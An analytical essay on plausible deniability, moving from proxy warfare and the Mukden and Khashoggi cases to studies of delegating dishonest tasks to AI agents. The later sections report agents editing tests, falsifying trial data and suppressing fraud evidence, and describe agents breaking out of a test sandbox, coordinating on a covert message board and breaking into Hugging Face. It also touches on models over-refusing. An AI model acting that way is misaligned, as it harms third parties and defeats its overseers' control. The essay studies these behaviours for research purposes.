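Proxies and cyberattacks make denial easier. To test how future officers would respond to them, Sukin and Hedgecock surveyed 735 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. Each cadet read about an imaginary attack in Somalia, where a small American force was helping train local troops. The casualties were four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians.

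The attacker was Iran's army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor, and the attack was either armed or cyber. Each cadet then chose one response for the United States. It could use armed force, a cyber operation or sanctions against either a state or the insurgents, denounce the attack, or do nothing.

Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it moved from a more covert form of conflict to a more open one. A cadet could do this by answering a cyberattack with armed force, or by answering a group's attack with a strike on the group's sponsor. By this measure, 40.7 percent of cadets escalated after a cyberattack, compared with 5.0 percent after an armed attack. After an attack by insurgents, 27.5 percent escalated, compared with 13.5 percent after an attack by Iran's army.

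These figures partly reflect how Sukin and Hedgecock defined escalation. The milder an attack is, the more responses exceed it. After an armed attack by Iran's army, nothing on the list counted as escalation, because the most a cadet could do was respond in kind. The researchers acknowledge this problem, but argue that real governments also have less room to escalate after a severe attack. To check that the definition did not explain the whole result, they calculated what would have happened if cadets had chosen responses at random. The table shows this for attacks by the Iranian-sponsored group.

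| Type of attack | Milder response | Response in kind | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, if cadets chose at random | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Cyberattack, actual choices | 16% | 30% | 54% |
| Armed attack, if cadets chose at random | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Armed attack, actual choices | 43% | 48% | 9% |

Random choice would have made escalation 14 points more common after the cyberattack than after the armed attack. The actual gap was 45 points, so the definition explains only part of the gap.

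About half of the cadets who read about Iran's army read about an armed attack, after which they could not escalate by definition. The 13.5 percent who escalated therefore all came from the other half, who read about a cyberattack, and about 27 percent of that half must have escalated. When the sponsored insurgents carried out the same cyberattack, 54 percent escalated. Counting the options in the same way, cadets choosing at random would have escalated about 29 percent of the time after the army's cyberattack and 43 percent after the insurgents'. Using a proxy does seem to have made escalation more likely here, but by less than the gap between 27 and 54 percent suggests.

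Cadets were nevertheless much less likely to want an armed strike on Iran when the attacker was a group it sponsored (7 percent) than when it was Iran's army (27 percent), although 71 percent of those who read about the sponsored group thought its ties with Iran were strong. Of the cadets who read about a group with no named sponsor, 58 percent thought a state was behind it. But 72 percent of them preferred to retaliate against the group, and only 8 percent against the state they suspected.

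The finding that deniable attacks cause more escalation is mostly about how far cadets went beyond the original attack, and much less about whether they retaliated at all. After adjusting for backgrounds and opinions, Sukin and Hedgecock found that cadets chose a military response (armed or cyber) about 5 percentage points more often when the sponsored group attacked than when Iran's army did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the group had no named sponsor, the difference from Iran's army was about 10 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

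The cadets' written explanations suggest that Iran escaped retaliation mainly because the group was a safer target. Many cadets wanted to discourage further attacks without starting a larger war. One wrote that "physically attacking Iran would cause way too much conflict in the long run", but that smaller groups still needed to learn that the attack was unacceptable. Few worried about whether they could prove Iran's involvement or how a strike would look to others.

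The scenario included no statement from Iran, so the cadets were reacting to an attack that Iran could deny rather than to an actual denial. Cadets also tend to be more hawkish than civilians, and a president would have more to consider than the cadets did.

### Voters and real crises

Proxies gave sponsors less protection in another set of experiments, whose participants were civilians. Williamson (2024), in *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?*, used three surveys to ask Americans about hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. When a proxy carried out the attack, respondents blamed the foreign government slightly less and were less eager to sanction its senior leaders. But the use of a proxy did not change their views on more forceful American responses.

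This looks inconsistent with the cadet results, in which support for an armed strike on Iran fell by three-quarters. One possible reason is that each cadet could choose only one response, so anyone who wanted to strike the insurgents could not also choose to strike Iran. Both studies still suggest that a sponsor's advantage is limited, because people were a little more forgiving toward the sponsor or aimed at someone else, but did not become peaceful.

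In *Escalation Management in Gray Zone Crises*, Wilkenfeld, Murauskaite and colleagues (2022) looked for the same pattern in history and found that states were more likely to respond with violence when a rival challenged them through a proxy than when it did so directly. The figures below come from their pre-publication slides (2021), which cover 369 challenges from 1963 to 2015.

| How the crisis began | Number of crises | Target responded with violence |
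|---|---|---|
| Violent act by a proxy | 71 | 79% |
| Violent act by a rival state | 138 | 58% |
| Nonviolent act by a proxy | 10 | 50% |
| Nonviolent act by a rival state | 150 | 29% |

Proxies started 81 of these crises and used violence in 71 of them, while states used violence in just under half of the crises they started themselves. After adjusting for factors such as the balance of power and the seriousness of the threat, Wilkenfeld and colleagues estimated that using a proxy raised the chance of a violent response by 22 percentage points overall, and by 18 points when the first act was violent.

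Murauskaite (2024), in *Key Factors in Crisis Escalation*, argues that people overestimate the deniability proxies provide. A militia usually can't impose sanctions or negotiate as a government can, and it may be fighting for its survival, so it turns to violence quickly. She writes that the decision to use a proxy "virtually guarantees" violence from the outset. These records don't support so strong a conclusion, because a sponsor may turn to a proxy when it has already decided on violence.

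The data also leave out some of a sponsor's successes. A case counts as a crisis only if the target sees a threat to its basic values, limited time to respond and a greater danger of fighting. A proxy attack so deniable or so minor that the target let it pass would not appear. The estimate for violent attacks is also somewhat fragile. An earlier draft, *Responding to Proxy Violence in International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Murauskaite and colleagues, 2020), found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

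Among crises that began with violence, the target attacked the rival state at some point in 68 percent of those started by a proxy, compared with 81 percent of those started by the rival itself. Wilkenfeld and colleagues called this result inconclusive because their statistical model did not fit well enough. Even if the difference is real, sponsors were still attacked in most of the crises that their proxies started, so using a proxy did not reliably protect them.

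### Why the proxy takes the blow

These results make sense if a government under attack wants to show that it will respond but also wants to avoid a war with the sponsor. It can do both by striking the proxy, which is usually weaker than the sponsor and which the sponsor may not think worth defending. This makes retaliation less dangerous and can make it more likely, but the sponsor often avoids the heaviest blow. The sponsor would have less protection if the government had to choose between striking it and doing nothing.

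This protection may weaken if the attacks continue. One of the cadets opposed holding Iran accountable "just yet" but favored stronger action if Iran kept this up. Iranian-backed militias had repeatedly attacked American forces before an American strike killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020. Destroying part of a militia does little to change the sponsor's incentives, so a target that wants the attacks to stop may eventually decide it has to strike the sponsor.

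None of these experiments varied whether the proxy had orders. The cadets learned that Iran sponsored the group, but not whether Iran had ordered the attack, hinted at it or tried to prevent it. The historical data do not settle whether orders matter either. Wilkenfeld and colleagues counted a group as a proxy only if its sponsor seemed to have some control over it, and they lacked good enough data to study sponsors' intentions. They found only a handful of cases in which a proxy had acted independently of its sponsor's wishes, and classifying these cases differently did not change their results.

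The studies therefore show what a sponsor gains by using an intermediary to carry out an attack, but not whether it gains more when the intermediary acts without orders. Two historical cases are more directly relevant to that question, because in both a government said that its own agents had exceeded their authority. This was largely true in the first case, but American intelligence officials concluded that it was not in the second.

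### The officers who seized Manchuria

On the night of September 18, 1931, Japanese officers set off a small explosion on a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, now Shenyang, in the Chinese region of Manchuria. They blamed Chinese soldiers and attacked the Chinese garrison. The officers belonged to the Kwantung Army, which guarded the railway and a nearby territory that Japan leased. Two of them, Itagaki Seishirō and Ishiwara Kanji, had planned the incident because they wanted Japan to take Manchuria and did not expect the government to order it.

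Rumors of a plot had reached Tokyo, and the army's leaders sent General Tatekawa Yoshitsugu to restrain the officers behind it. Tatekawa, who sympathized with the officers, arrived on the evening of the attack and went to a restaurant without delivering his message.

The next day the Japanese cabinet decided not to let the fighting spread, but the army kept advancing. The Japanese commander in Korea sent troops across the border without the emperor's permission, and the cabinet afterward agreed to pay for them. Japan assured the League of Nations that its troops would withdraw once Japanese lives and property were safe, but they occupied the rest of Manchuria. In March 1932 the occupiers set up a puppet state called Manchukuo, which Japan formally recognized that September.

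At first, the belief that Tokyo had lost control worked in Japan's favor. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, saw the Japanese foreign minister, Shidehara Kijūrō, as a moderate trying to rein in the army. He avoided strong public pressure in the early weeks partly because he feared it would weaken Shidehara. The disavowal was effective because it was largely true and gave foreign governments a reason to think that patience would help.

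The excuse became less believable as the Japanese government accepted more of what the army had taken. In January 1932 Stimson announced that the United States would not recognize the results of the seizure. A League commission under the British peer Lord Lytton concluded that the Japanese operations on the night of the explosion were not legitimate self-defense. In February 1933 the League's assembly adopted a report against Japan. Only Japan voted no, and it then announced that it would leave the League. Japan lost standing but kept Manchuria, as no state imposed economic sanctions or tried to drive its army out.

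The government also lost control of its own officers, the same kind of harm that Eisenhower feared over the U-2. The cabinet that had tried to limit the fighting fell in December 1931. The following May, naval officers assassinated the next prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, and no party leader headed a Japanese government again until after the Second World War. Mukden was only one cause, since some officers had already been plotting against civilian government. But Ishiwara's superiors promoted him, and other officers could see that he had benefited from disobedience. When he tried in 1936 to stop Kwantung Army officers from pushing into Inner Mongolia, one of them reportedly answered that they were only following his example.

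There is little sign that the cabinet wanted officers who would act without orders. It accepted the gains partly because reversing them meant confronting the army. A principal can thus benefit from an escalation it did not seek, and then no longer be able to stop the next one.

### The killing of Jamal Khashoggi

Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist who criticized his government in the *Washington Post*, entered the Saudi consulate in Istanbul on October 2, 2018, to collect papers for his marriage. A team of Saudi agents killed him inside. The Saudi government first said he had left the building alive. More than two weeks later, it said he had died in a fight. The foreign minister, Adel al-Jubeir, called the killing a "rogue operation" and said Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the country's effective ruler, had not known about it. Saudi prosecutors later said the team had orders to bring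 Khashoggi home, by force if necessary, and that its leader in Istanbul had decided to kill him.

That account resembles the case of an agent who goes beyond his instructions, but the earlier false denials gave people little reason to trust it. In February 2021 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its assessment that the crown prince had approved an operation to capture or kill Khashoggi.

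The intelligence officials relied on the crown prince's control over decisions in the kingdom, the involvement of one of his main advisers and several of his bodyguards, and his support for using violence to silence critics abroad. They did not publish an order or a recording of one, but they thought it highly unlikely that Saudi officials would have carried out such an operation without his authorization. The obedient agent in the worked example has the same weakness. Japan could plausibly say that it had lost control of its officers, but a ruler known for tight control could not easily say that about his own bodyguards. The officials' conclusion is still an inference, and "capture or kill" leaves open whether he specifically chose the killing.

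Most of the punishment for the killing of Jamal Khashoggi fell on people below Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. The United States imposed sanctions on 17 Saudis in November 2018. A Saudi court convicted eight people and sentenced five of them to death, but later reduced those sentences to 20 years in prison. It acquitted Ahmed al-Asiri, a former deputy intelligence chief, and prosecutors did not charge Saud al-Qahtani, an adviser to the crown prince. When the United States published its intelligence assessment of the killing in 2021, it restricted visas for 76 Saudis and imposed sanctions on al-Asiri and the unit that included the crown prince's bodyguards, but not on the crown prince himself.

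In December 2018 the US Senate unanimously passed a resolution that held Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman responsible for the killing of Jamal Khashoggi, and some foreign leaders and companies avoided him for a time. In 2019 he said he took responsibility because the killing had happened "under my watch", but he still denied ordering it. Joe Biden had promised as a candidate to make Saudi Arabia a pariah, but as president he met the crown prince in Jeddah in July 2022.

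The disavowal explains only part of this leniency. Saudi Arabia was also a major oil producer, a buyer of American weapons and a partner against Iran. In November 2018 President Trump said that "maybe he did and maybe he didn't" when discussing whether the crown prince knew about the killing, and that the United States would remain a steadfast partner either way. Washington might well have spared the crown prince even if he had admitted giving the order. But an admission would have made sparing him much harder to defend, and the story of a rogue team gave the American government other people to punish.

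## What people ask of AI agents when they can stay vague, and whom others blame

The Saudi government blamed its own men for killing Khashoggi. A firm or government that uses an *AI agent*, an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running code or sending messages, could blame the software instead. The user can ask for a result without specifying the means, as Wymer did with Baugh at eBay. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people use such vague requests to get dishonest work done, and whether others then blame them less.

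### A dial between accuracy and profit

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people report die rolls for money. Each participant saw ten rolls in private and, for each roll, earned the number they reported in US cents, so reporting a six earned six cents whatever the die had shown. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and instructed it by writing a rule for each possible roll, by choosing one of three sets of example reports to train it on (honest, sometimes inflated, or always six), or by setting a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

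| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | About 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for a machine | About 75% |
| Chose the machine's training examples | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

Two studies, with 597 and 801 participants, gave nearly the same figures. Köbis and colleagues attribute them to people's discomfort at seeing themselves, or being seen by others, as dishonest. A person who turns a dial toward profit hasn't plainly told the machine to lie, as they would have by writing "if the die shows two, report six." The researchers did not expect so many people to write dishonest rules, though. The fall in honesty from 95 to 75 percent suggests that handing over the reporting made cheating easier even for people who had to write explicit instructions for it.

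People could still predict what would happen when they used the vaguer methods. When the researchers showed the training examples to a separate group, the most common prediction of the machine's behavior was correct for each set. So the people who chose dishonest examples probably knew roughly what they would get, and avoided only having to say it. The dial is harder to interpret, because some people may have taken the profit setting as an invitation to use it. The result held when the researchers relabeled the ends "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", but the new labels still presented profit as a legitimate choice.

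Nobody in this experiment could punish the participants, so the dial protected their self-respect, or perhaps their standing with the researchers. A president or chief executive who fears punishment has another reason to be vague. But participants could earn at most 60 cents from the dice, and cheating took money only from a research budget. Köbis and colleagues cite evidence that cheating at dice predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices, so the task is a reasonable guide to petty dishonesty. It is a much weaker guide to sabotage or an attack on a rival, where the harm is far greater and several people usually take part in the decision.

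In the second study, participants could choose between using the machine and reporting the rolls themselves. The researchers predicted that more people would delegate when they could give vague instructions. About half delegated regardless of how they could instruct the machine, although vagueness did change what they asked for. This is evidence against the idea that people seek out an agent because it gives them deniability, at least when so little is at stake.

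### Requests in plain language

People usually instruct today's AI agents in ordinary words, which can give an order or only hint at one. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the dice task, for both a human agent and a machine. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules and far less than with the dial. The researchers found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from machines than from humans.

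Outside readers judged that 40 percent of the instructions were requests for cheating. They disagreed with the writers mostly about partial cheating, which the readers saw in 25 percent of instructions and the writers in 10 percent. Some writers may have hinted at cheating without admitting it, even to themselves, or the readers may have mistaken clumsy wording for hints.

A similar experiment with taxes did find a small difference. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, which was subject to a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they meant human agents to declare 85.0 percent of it and machines to declare 82.9 percent. That gap could matter to a tax authority, but it is too small to suggest that people are eager to use machines for dishonest work.

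Human and machine agents differed much more in how they responded. The researchers recruited 975 people to act as agents and paid them to follow the instructions they received. Across the dice and tax experiments, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating, while machines carried out about 60 to 95 percent. In the dice task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98 percent of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79 percent. The difference remained when the researchers gave each type of agent the instructions meant for the other, so the wording did not cause it.

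In a supplementary study, people saw how various agents had reported past die rolls and picked one to report for them, without giving it any instructions. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Their choice closely resembles a leader's decision to employ a zealot, because they knew what kind of agent they were getting and never had to ask it for anything. But they had no reason to fear other people's judgment, so the study cannot show whether they would have chosen the same agent if someone might later ask why.

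### Whether current models still obey

The models in those experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models differ greatly from one another. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in 40 simulated workplaces. Each agent had a job, a target and rules to follow, and could reach the target more easily by breaking the rules.

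The researchers wrote two versions of every task. In one, the user demanded a result, for example "We must ensure that the analysis shows statistical significance". In the other, the user only mentioned what success would bring, for example "A PASS from the validation script indicates a good chance of acceptance". The table shows the share of runs in which an agent deliberately broke the rules.

| Model | When the user demanded the result | When the user only mentioned it |
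|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.2% | 56.4% |
| Average of all 12 models | 33% | 29% |

Each figure comes from about 40 runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. But on average, mentioning the target produced nearly as much rule-breaking as demanding it. A user who wanted the result even if the agent had to break rules would therefore lose little by mentioning the target rather than demanding it.

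In one run, the user demanded a result from an agent built on MiniMax M2.7, which had to invite 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial. Its instructions said to recruit only patients who genuinely qualified. The agent found only 30, so it decided, with no evidence, that the laboratory results of 25 others were probably data errors and overwrote them with values that met the requirement. Li and colleagues designed such situations to tempt the agents, and they caution that the figures do not estimate how often agents misbehave in real workplaces.

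Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave agents 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agents to follow the specification, leave the test file alone and pass every test, but no honest solution could do all three. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 percent, either by editing the tests or by writing code that gave the wrong answer the faulty test expected. In their reasoning, these three models recognized the contradiction in 95 percent of cases, but they clearly reported it in only 27 percent.

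"Cheated" is a slightly harsh word for some of this, because the instructions conflicted, so a model had to break one of them. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, none of the seven models they tried cheated in any of the 280 runs that followed. So a user can stop this kind of misconduct with one sentence if he foresees the contradiction. A user who knows about the contradiction and leaves the sentence out is much less innocent.

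Asking the model beforehand would not have warned users. GPT-5.6 Sol never endorsed a shortcut in hypothetical dilemmas, yet it cheated in most of the programming runs. Users could be sincerely reassured by such answers, or could dishonestly quote them afterward in their own defense.

Current models often refuse requests that are openly about breaking a rule. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 model versions to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and the models refused 75.4 percent of the time. Models resisted much less in other tests. *TenetBench* (2026) reports that eleven of the models tested fulfilled most requests that conflicted with professional codes of ethics, usually without comment. In a simulation from Rivasseau's *I must delete the evidence* (2026), most of the 16 recent models tested suppressed evidence of fraud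 and harm to protect a company's profits.

These tests used different models and requests, so their figures are not directly comparable. One possible explanation is that models mainly refuse requests that look like rule-breaking. If so, a user who wants something improper may now get further by stating a goal than by ordering the act, whereas in 2023 and 2024 a plain order for a false report nearly always worked. Even a user who did not care about blame would then have a reason to be vague. Confirming this would require giving the same current models both an explicit order to do wrong and a bare goal, which none of these experiments did.

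### Who takes the blame when the AI chose the crime

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to judge a fictional crime. An AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank, and investigators trace the crime to the AI's conversation with a user named Henry Brown, who wanted money for a political campaign. Each participant read one of three versions of the story and rated Brown and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100.

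| What Brown did | Blame on Brown | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking the bank | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Asked the AI to make money quickly, and it chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Only mentioned his plans and need for money, and the AI acted by itself | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Brown's blame fell by 37 points when he did not name the crime, and no further when he did not ask for anything. Participants apparently cared about who had chosen the hacking, and hardly at all about whether Brown had requested money or merely said that he needed some. They still gave him about half of the maximum blame when he had only talked about his political hopes.

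The wording of the stories may have widened the gap. Only the version with the explicit order described Brown as "a malicious user". The version with the vague request also stated that he had not asked for a crime and that the AI had taken the initiative. A real jury or a rival government would have to work this out from incomplete evidence, and might suspect that the principal had hoped for the crime. Participants were judging a careless man, so a principal who secretly wanted the crime would probably get less leniency from a suspicious audience.

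Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so the AI made the request and a human did the hacking. When the AI asked only for money and the human chose to hack, participants rated the human's blame at 93.9 and the AI's at 25.9. A human who made a vague request received about twice as much blame as an AI that made the same request. When the instruction to hack was explicit, participants rated the human's blame at about 87 whether he gave the instruction or carried it out.

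None of these stories involved two humans, so the scores cannot show whether an AI agent shields its user from blame better than a human subordinate would. But Carro and Lagnado compare their results with an earlier experiment by Cheung and colleagues, in which one person told another to do something wrong. Participants in that experiment generally saw the person who carried out the instruction as the main cause. When an AI carried out an explicit instruction, participants saw the human who gave it as the main cause, perhaps because they regarded the AI as a tool with no real power to refuse. An AI agent may therefore protect someone who gives explicit orders less than a human subordinate would, and may protect its user only when it chooses the means itself.

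Users also received less blame when there was somebody else to blame. In another study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, which had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants judged the AI about as harshly as before but Brown more leniently, especially when his request had been vague. In a further study, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the crime and a separate tool that carried it out. Brown's blame for the vague request then dropped from 49.7 to 28.2, but splitting the AI made no significant difference to his blame when he had ordered the hacking.

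The groups were recruited for different studies, but differences in recruitment are unlikely to explain a drop of more than 20 points. The drop also fits Knight and Goldstein's finding that complicated corporate structures reduce blame. Many businesses assemble their agents from several companies' products, so they could usually blame someone else. A state or firm that builds and runs its own agent would find this harder.

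Some people blame the AI itself, which cannot pay a fine or go to prison. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI. Just over a third assigned some of the fault to the AI in at least one case. One juror assigned 65 percent of the fault to an AI that had deleted a business's data, and saw no need to blame the company behind the AI separately because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

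The researchers then told the jurors that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide the blame again. Three jurors had originally assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company that ran the AI, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One gave the AI's whole share to the company. Another increased the other three shares in proportion. The third lowered the company's share from 40 percent to 30 and raised the victim's to 25 and the user's to 45.

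When a juror had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user in 73 percent of cases. In 27 percent of cases, the victim or the user gained more than a proportional share. Jurors might therefore reject a company's attempt to blame its software without returning that blame to the company. These jurors read short summaries and did not deliberate together, and nobody in the stories had intended any harm.

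### Whether a machine is better cover than a person

After the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa's domestic fares in Germany rose sharply, and Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The public stayed angry, and the head of the German cartel office replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". A draft of *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) used this case to introduce an experiment that tested whether he was right.

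In Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), 149 participants at a German university solved logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was another person for some, and for others an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participants whose pay was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's earnings by up to 40 units, or four euros.

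When things went wrong, participants still gave decision-makers small rewards on average. In the group with the algorithm, decision-makers received 8.5 units if they had made the mistake themselves and 13.0 if the algorithm had made it. In the group with human delegates, they received 7.3 units for their own mistakes and 8.3 for a delegate's. Only the difference in the algorithm group was statistically significant, so Feier and colleagues concluded that machines can help people escape punishment where human delegates do not.

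This is weaker support than it sounds. To show that machines protect people better, the gain of 4.4 units with the algorithm would have to be reliably larger than the gain of 1.0 with a person. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. The harm was also an honest mistake on a puzzle. People may forgive a decision-maker for trusting a program that failed, but still punish one whose program attacked somebody.

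The participants seem to have delegated to get the right answer for the person whose pay depended on it, rather than to protect themselves. They delegated to the algorithm in 56 percent of cases and to another person in 46 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who delegated were mostly people who thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, found no advantage in blaming a machine. Decision-makers in their experiment could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some first read advice written by a person or by GPT-4. Then 633 Americans could punish them, giving up one point for every three they took away.

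The punishers spent an average of 5.4 points on selfish decision-makers who had received no advice. They spent slightly over 4.3 points on those who had followed selfish advice, whether it came from a person or from the AI. They punished decision-makers who had ignored advice to be generous more heavily, again with no significant difference between the two sources. The punishers said selfish decision-makers were more responsible when an AI had advised them than when a person had, but did not punish them more. Blame scores like Carro and Lagnado's may therefore not predict what people would do to a principal.

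The results are easier to reconcile if people mainly punish whoever made the harmful choice, as they mostly did in the Zurich experiments with human delegates. Leib and colleagues' decision-makers chose selfishly themselves, so having listened to someone reduced their punishment only modestly, no matter who it was. In Feier and colleagues' experiment, the algorithm produced the wrong answer, and in the story of the vague request, the AI chose the crime. If so, a principal gains from an AI agent because it makes the choice for him. It is still uncertain whether he gains more than he would from a human agent.

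A government under attack may see this differently from these participants. It can strike a militia instead of the militia's sponsor, but an AI agent has no camps or commanders to strike. To show that it will respond, the government would have to act against the people and computers that run the agent, and these may belong to the sponsor. An AI agent could therefore give a state less protection from retaliation than a militia does, even if it made ordinary citizens less inclined to blame the state. This is a guess based on how states have treated proxies, since no one in these experiments was deciding whether to risk a war.

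### Why honest users leave the means open too

People have good reasons to want an agent that works out what they mean. Someone who asks an agent to book a conference trip expects it to avoid flights that land after the opening talk without being told. Users who had to list every such condition might as well book the trip themselves.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) sets out this reason in a simple model. The best action is *a* = *ω* + *θ*, where *ω* stands for the facts of the problem and *θ* for the person's preferences. People know their preferences, but learning the facts takes attention. They can avoid that effort by handing the decision to an AI, which may be biased and does not know their individual preferences. If the facts are hard enough to work out, the AI still chooses better than they would. So an AI that could also infer *θ* would be even more useful,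 and users would pay for that ability whether or not they wanted deniability.

The same model allows for innocent mistakes. People tend to assume that an AI will choose as humans in general would, or as they themselves would, which can distort their decisions about when to delegate. A user who overestimates how much an agent shares his scruples may give it a goal without saying how to reach it, then be genuinely shocked by the method it chooses.

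A principal's decision to use an AI agent that infers intent is poor evidence that he wanted something to blame, because firms have ordinary work for such agents, just as every president has ordinary work for a national security adviser. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of firms want an agent they can blame, and that 95 percent of those firms and 90 percent of the others use agents that infer intent. Learning that a firm uses one then raises the probability that it wants an agent to blame from 5 percent to only 5.3 percent.

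A firm's later treatment of the agent can be better evidence of its motives. Suppose a firm knows that its agent has repeatedly broken rules to reach its targets and that one added sentence would stop it, but leaves the instructions unchanged. If half of the firms that want cover would do this, and only 5 percent of the others, the probability that this firm wants cover rises from 5 percent to about 34 percent. Carelessness would still be the likelier explanation. A firm might also keep a badly behaved agent because it is cheaper or writes better code than other agents.

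## What happened when AI agents took hostile steps unasked

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could attack software, and it kept transcripts of their actions and written reasoning, so investigators could compare what the company had asked for with what the agents did.

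### What the agents were told and what they did

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a *flag*, as proof that it got in. The agents were told to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. It had also turned off the filters that stop its public models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure the most the models could do.

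The test's designers estimate that the specified weakness offers no way into 30 to 40 percent of the programs, which left those tasks with no honest solution. Ozer and Nti's contradictory programming tasks posed a similar problem, and some models cheated on those too.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents with impossible tasks discovered they could leave messages for one another in a software library they all used. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents had run commands on 41 Hugging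 Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They soon worked out the flags, but wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts to check how they had done it. METR concluded that the agents searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how this grader worked.

The agents knew they were going beyond their task. One reasoned that the user had asked it to exploit the target, "not external HF", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued, writing "GO authorization arrived!" OpenAI had given no such authorization. The officials who helped Oliver North supply the Contras had likewise taken a colleague's request as a sign that higher officials approved. A researcher suggested to METR that the agents may have followed one another's instructions because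 OpenAI had trained them to collaborate on some tasks. A few agents refused to join in, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

The agents at Hugging Face escalated without orders, as Poindexter did, but he believed he was doing what Reagan would want. The agents' instructions explicitly ruled out their approach, and they reasoned mostly about the test score and one another, and little about what OpenAI might want. They were closer to the Dominican dissidents who went ahead after Washington had told them to stop.

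### What OpenAI gained and what it said

The attack gained OpenAI nothing on the test. OpenAI's version of the grader never checked how an agent had found the flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had. The incident also led the company to pause some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test. OpenAI thought they had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions. METR later found that they were mostly trying to understand the grader, which is a somewhat different motive. Investigators needed weeks to work out what the agents had been trying to do, even with access to their reasoning.

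OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on August 26, 2026, described the break-in as a "warning shot" and evidence that agents could take "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI was disavowing the break-in, but it also accepted that the agents were its own, said the incident should never have occurred, and listed several of its own failures. The Saudi government, by contrast, first denied that Khashoggi was dead and then blamed his killers.

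OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the attack. Hugging Face had already announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and was reconstructing the attack. According to OpenAI, its own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the next day its staff linked the alarm to the break-in and contacted Hugging Face.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and some agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents taking ExploitGym and using a message board to move through the company's network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped, a decision highlighted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

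On July 4 the agents' activity knocked the shared software library offline. Staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the library. They closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage had not understood what the message board meant.

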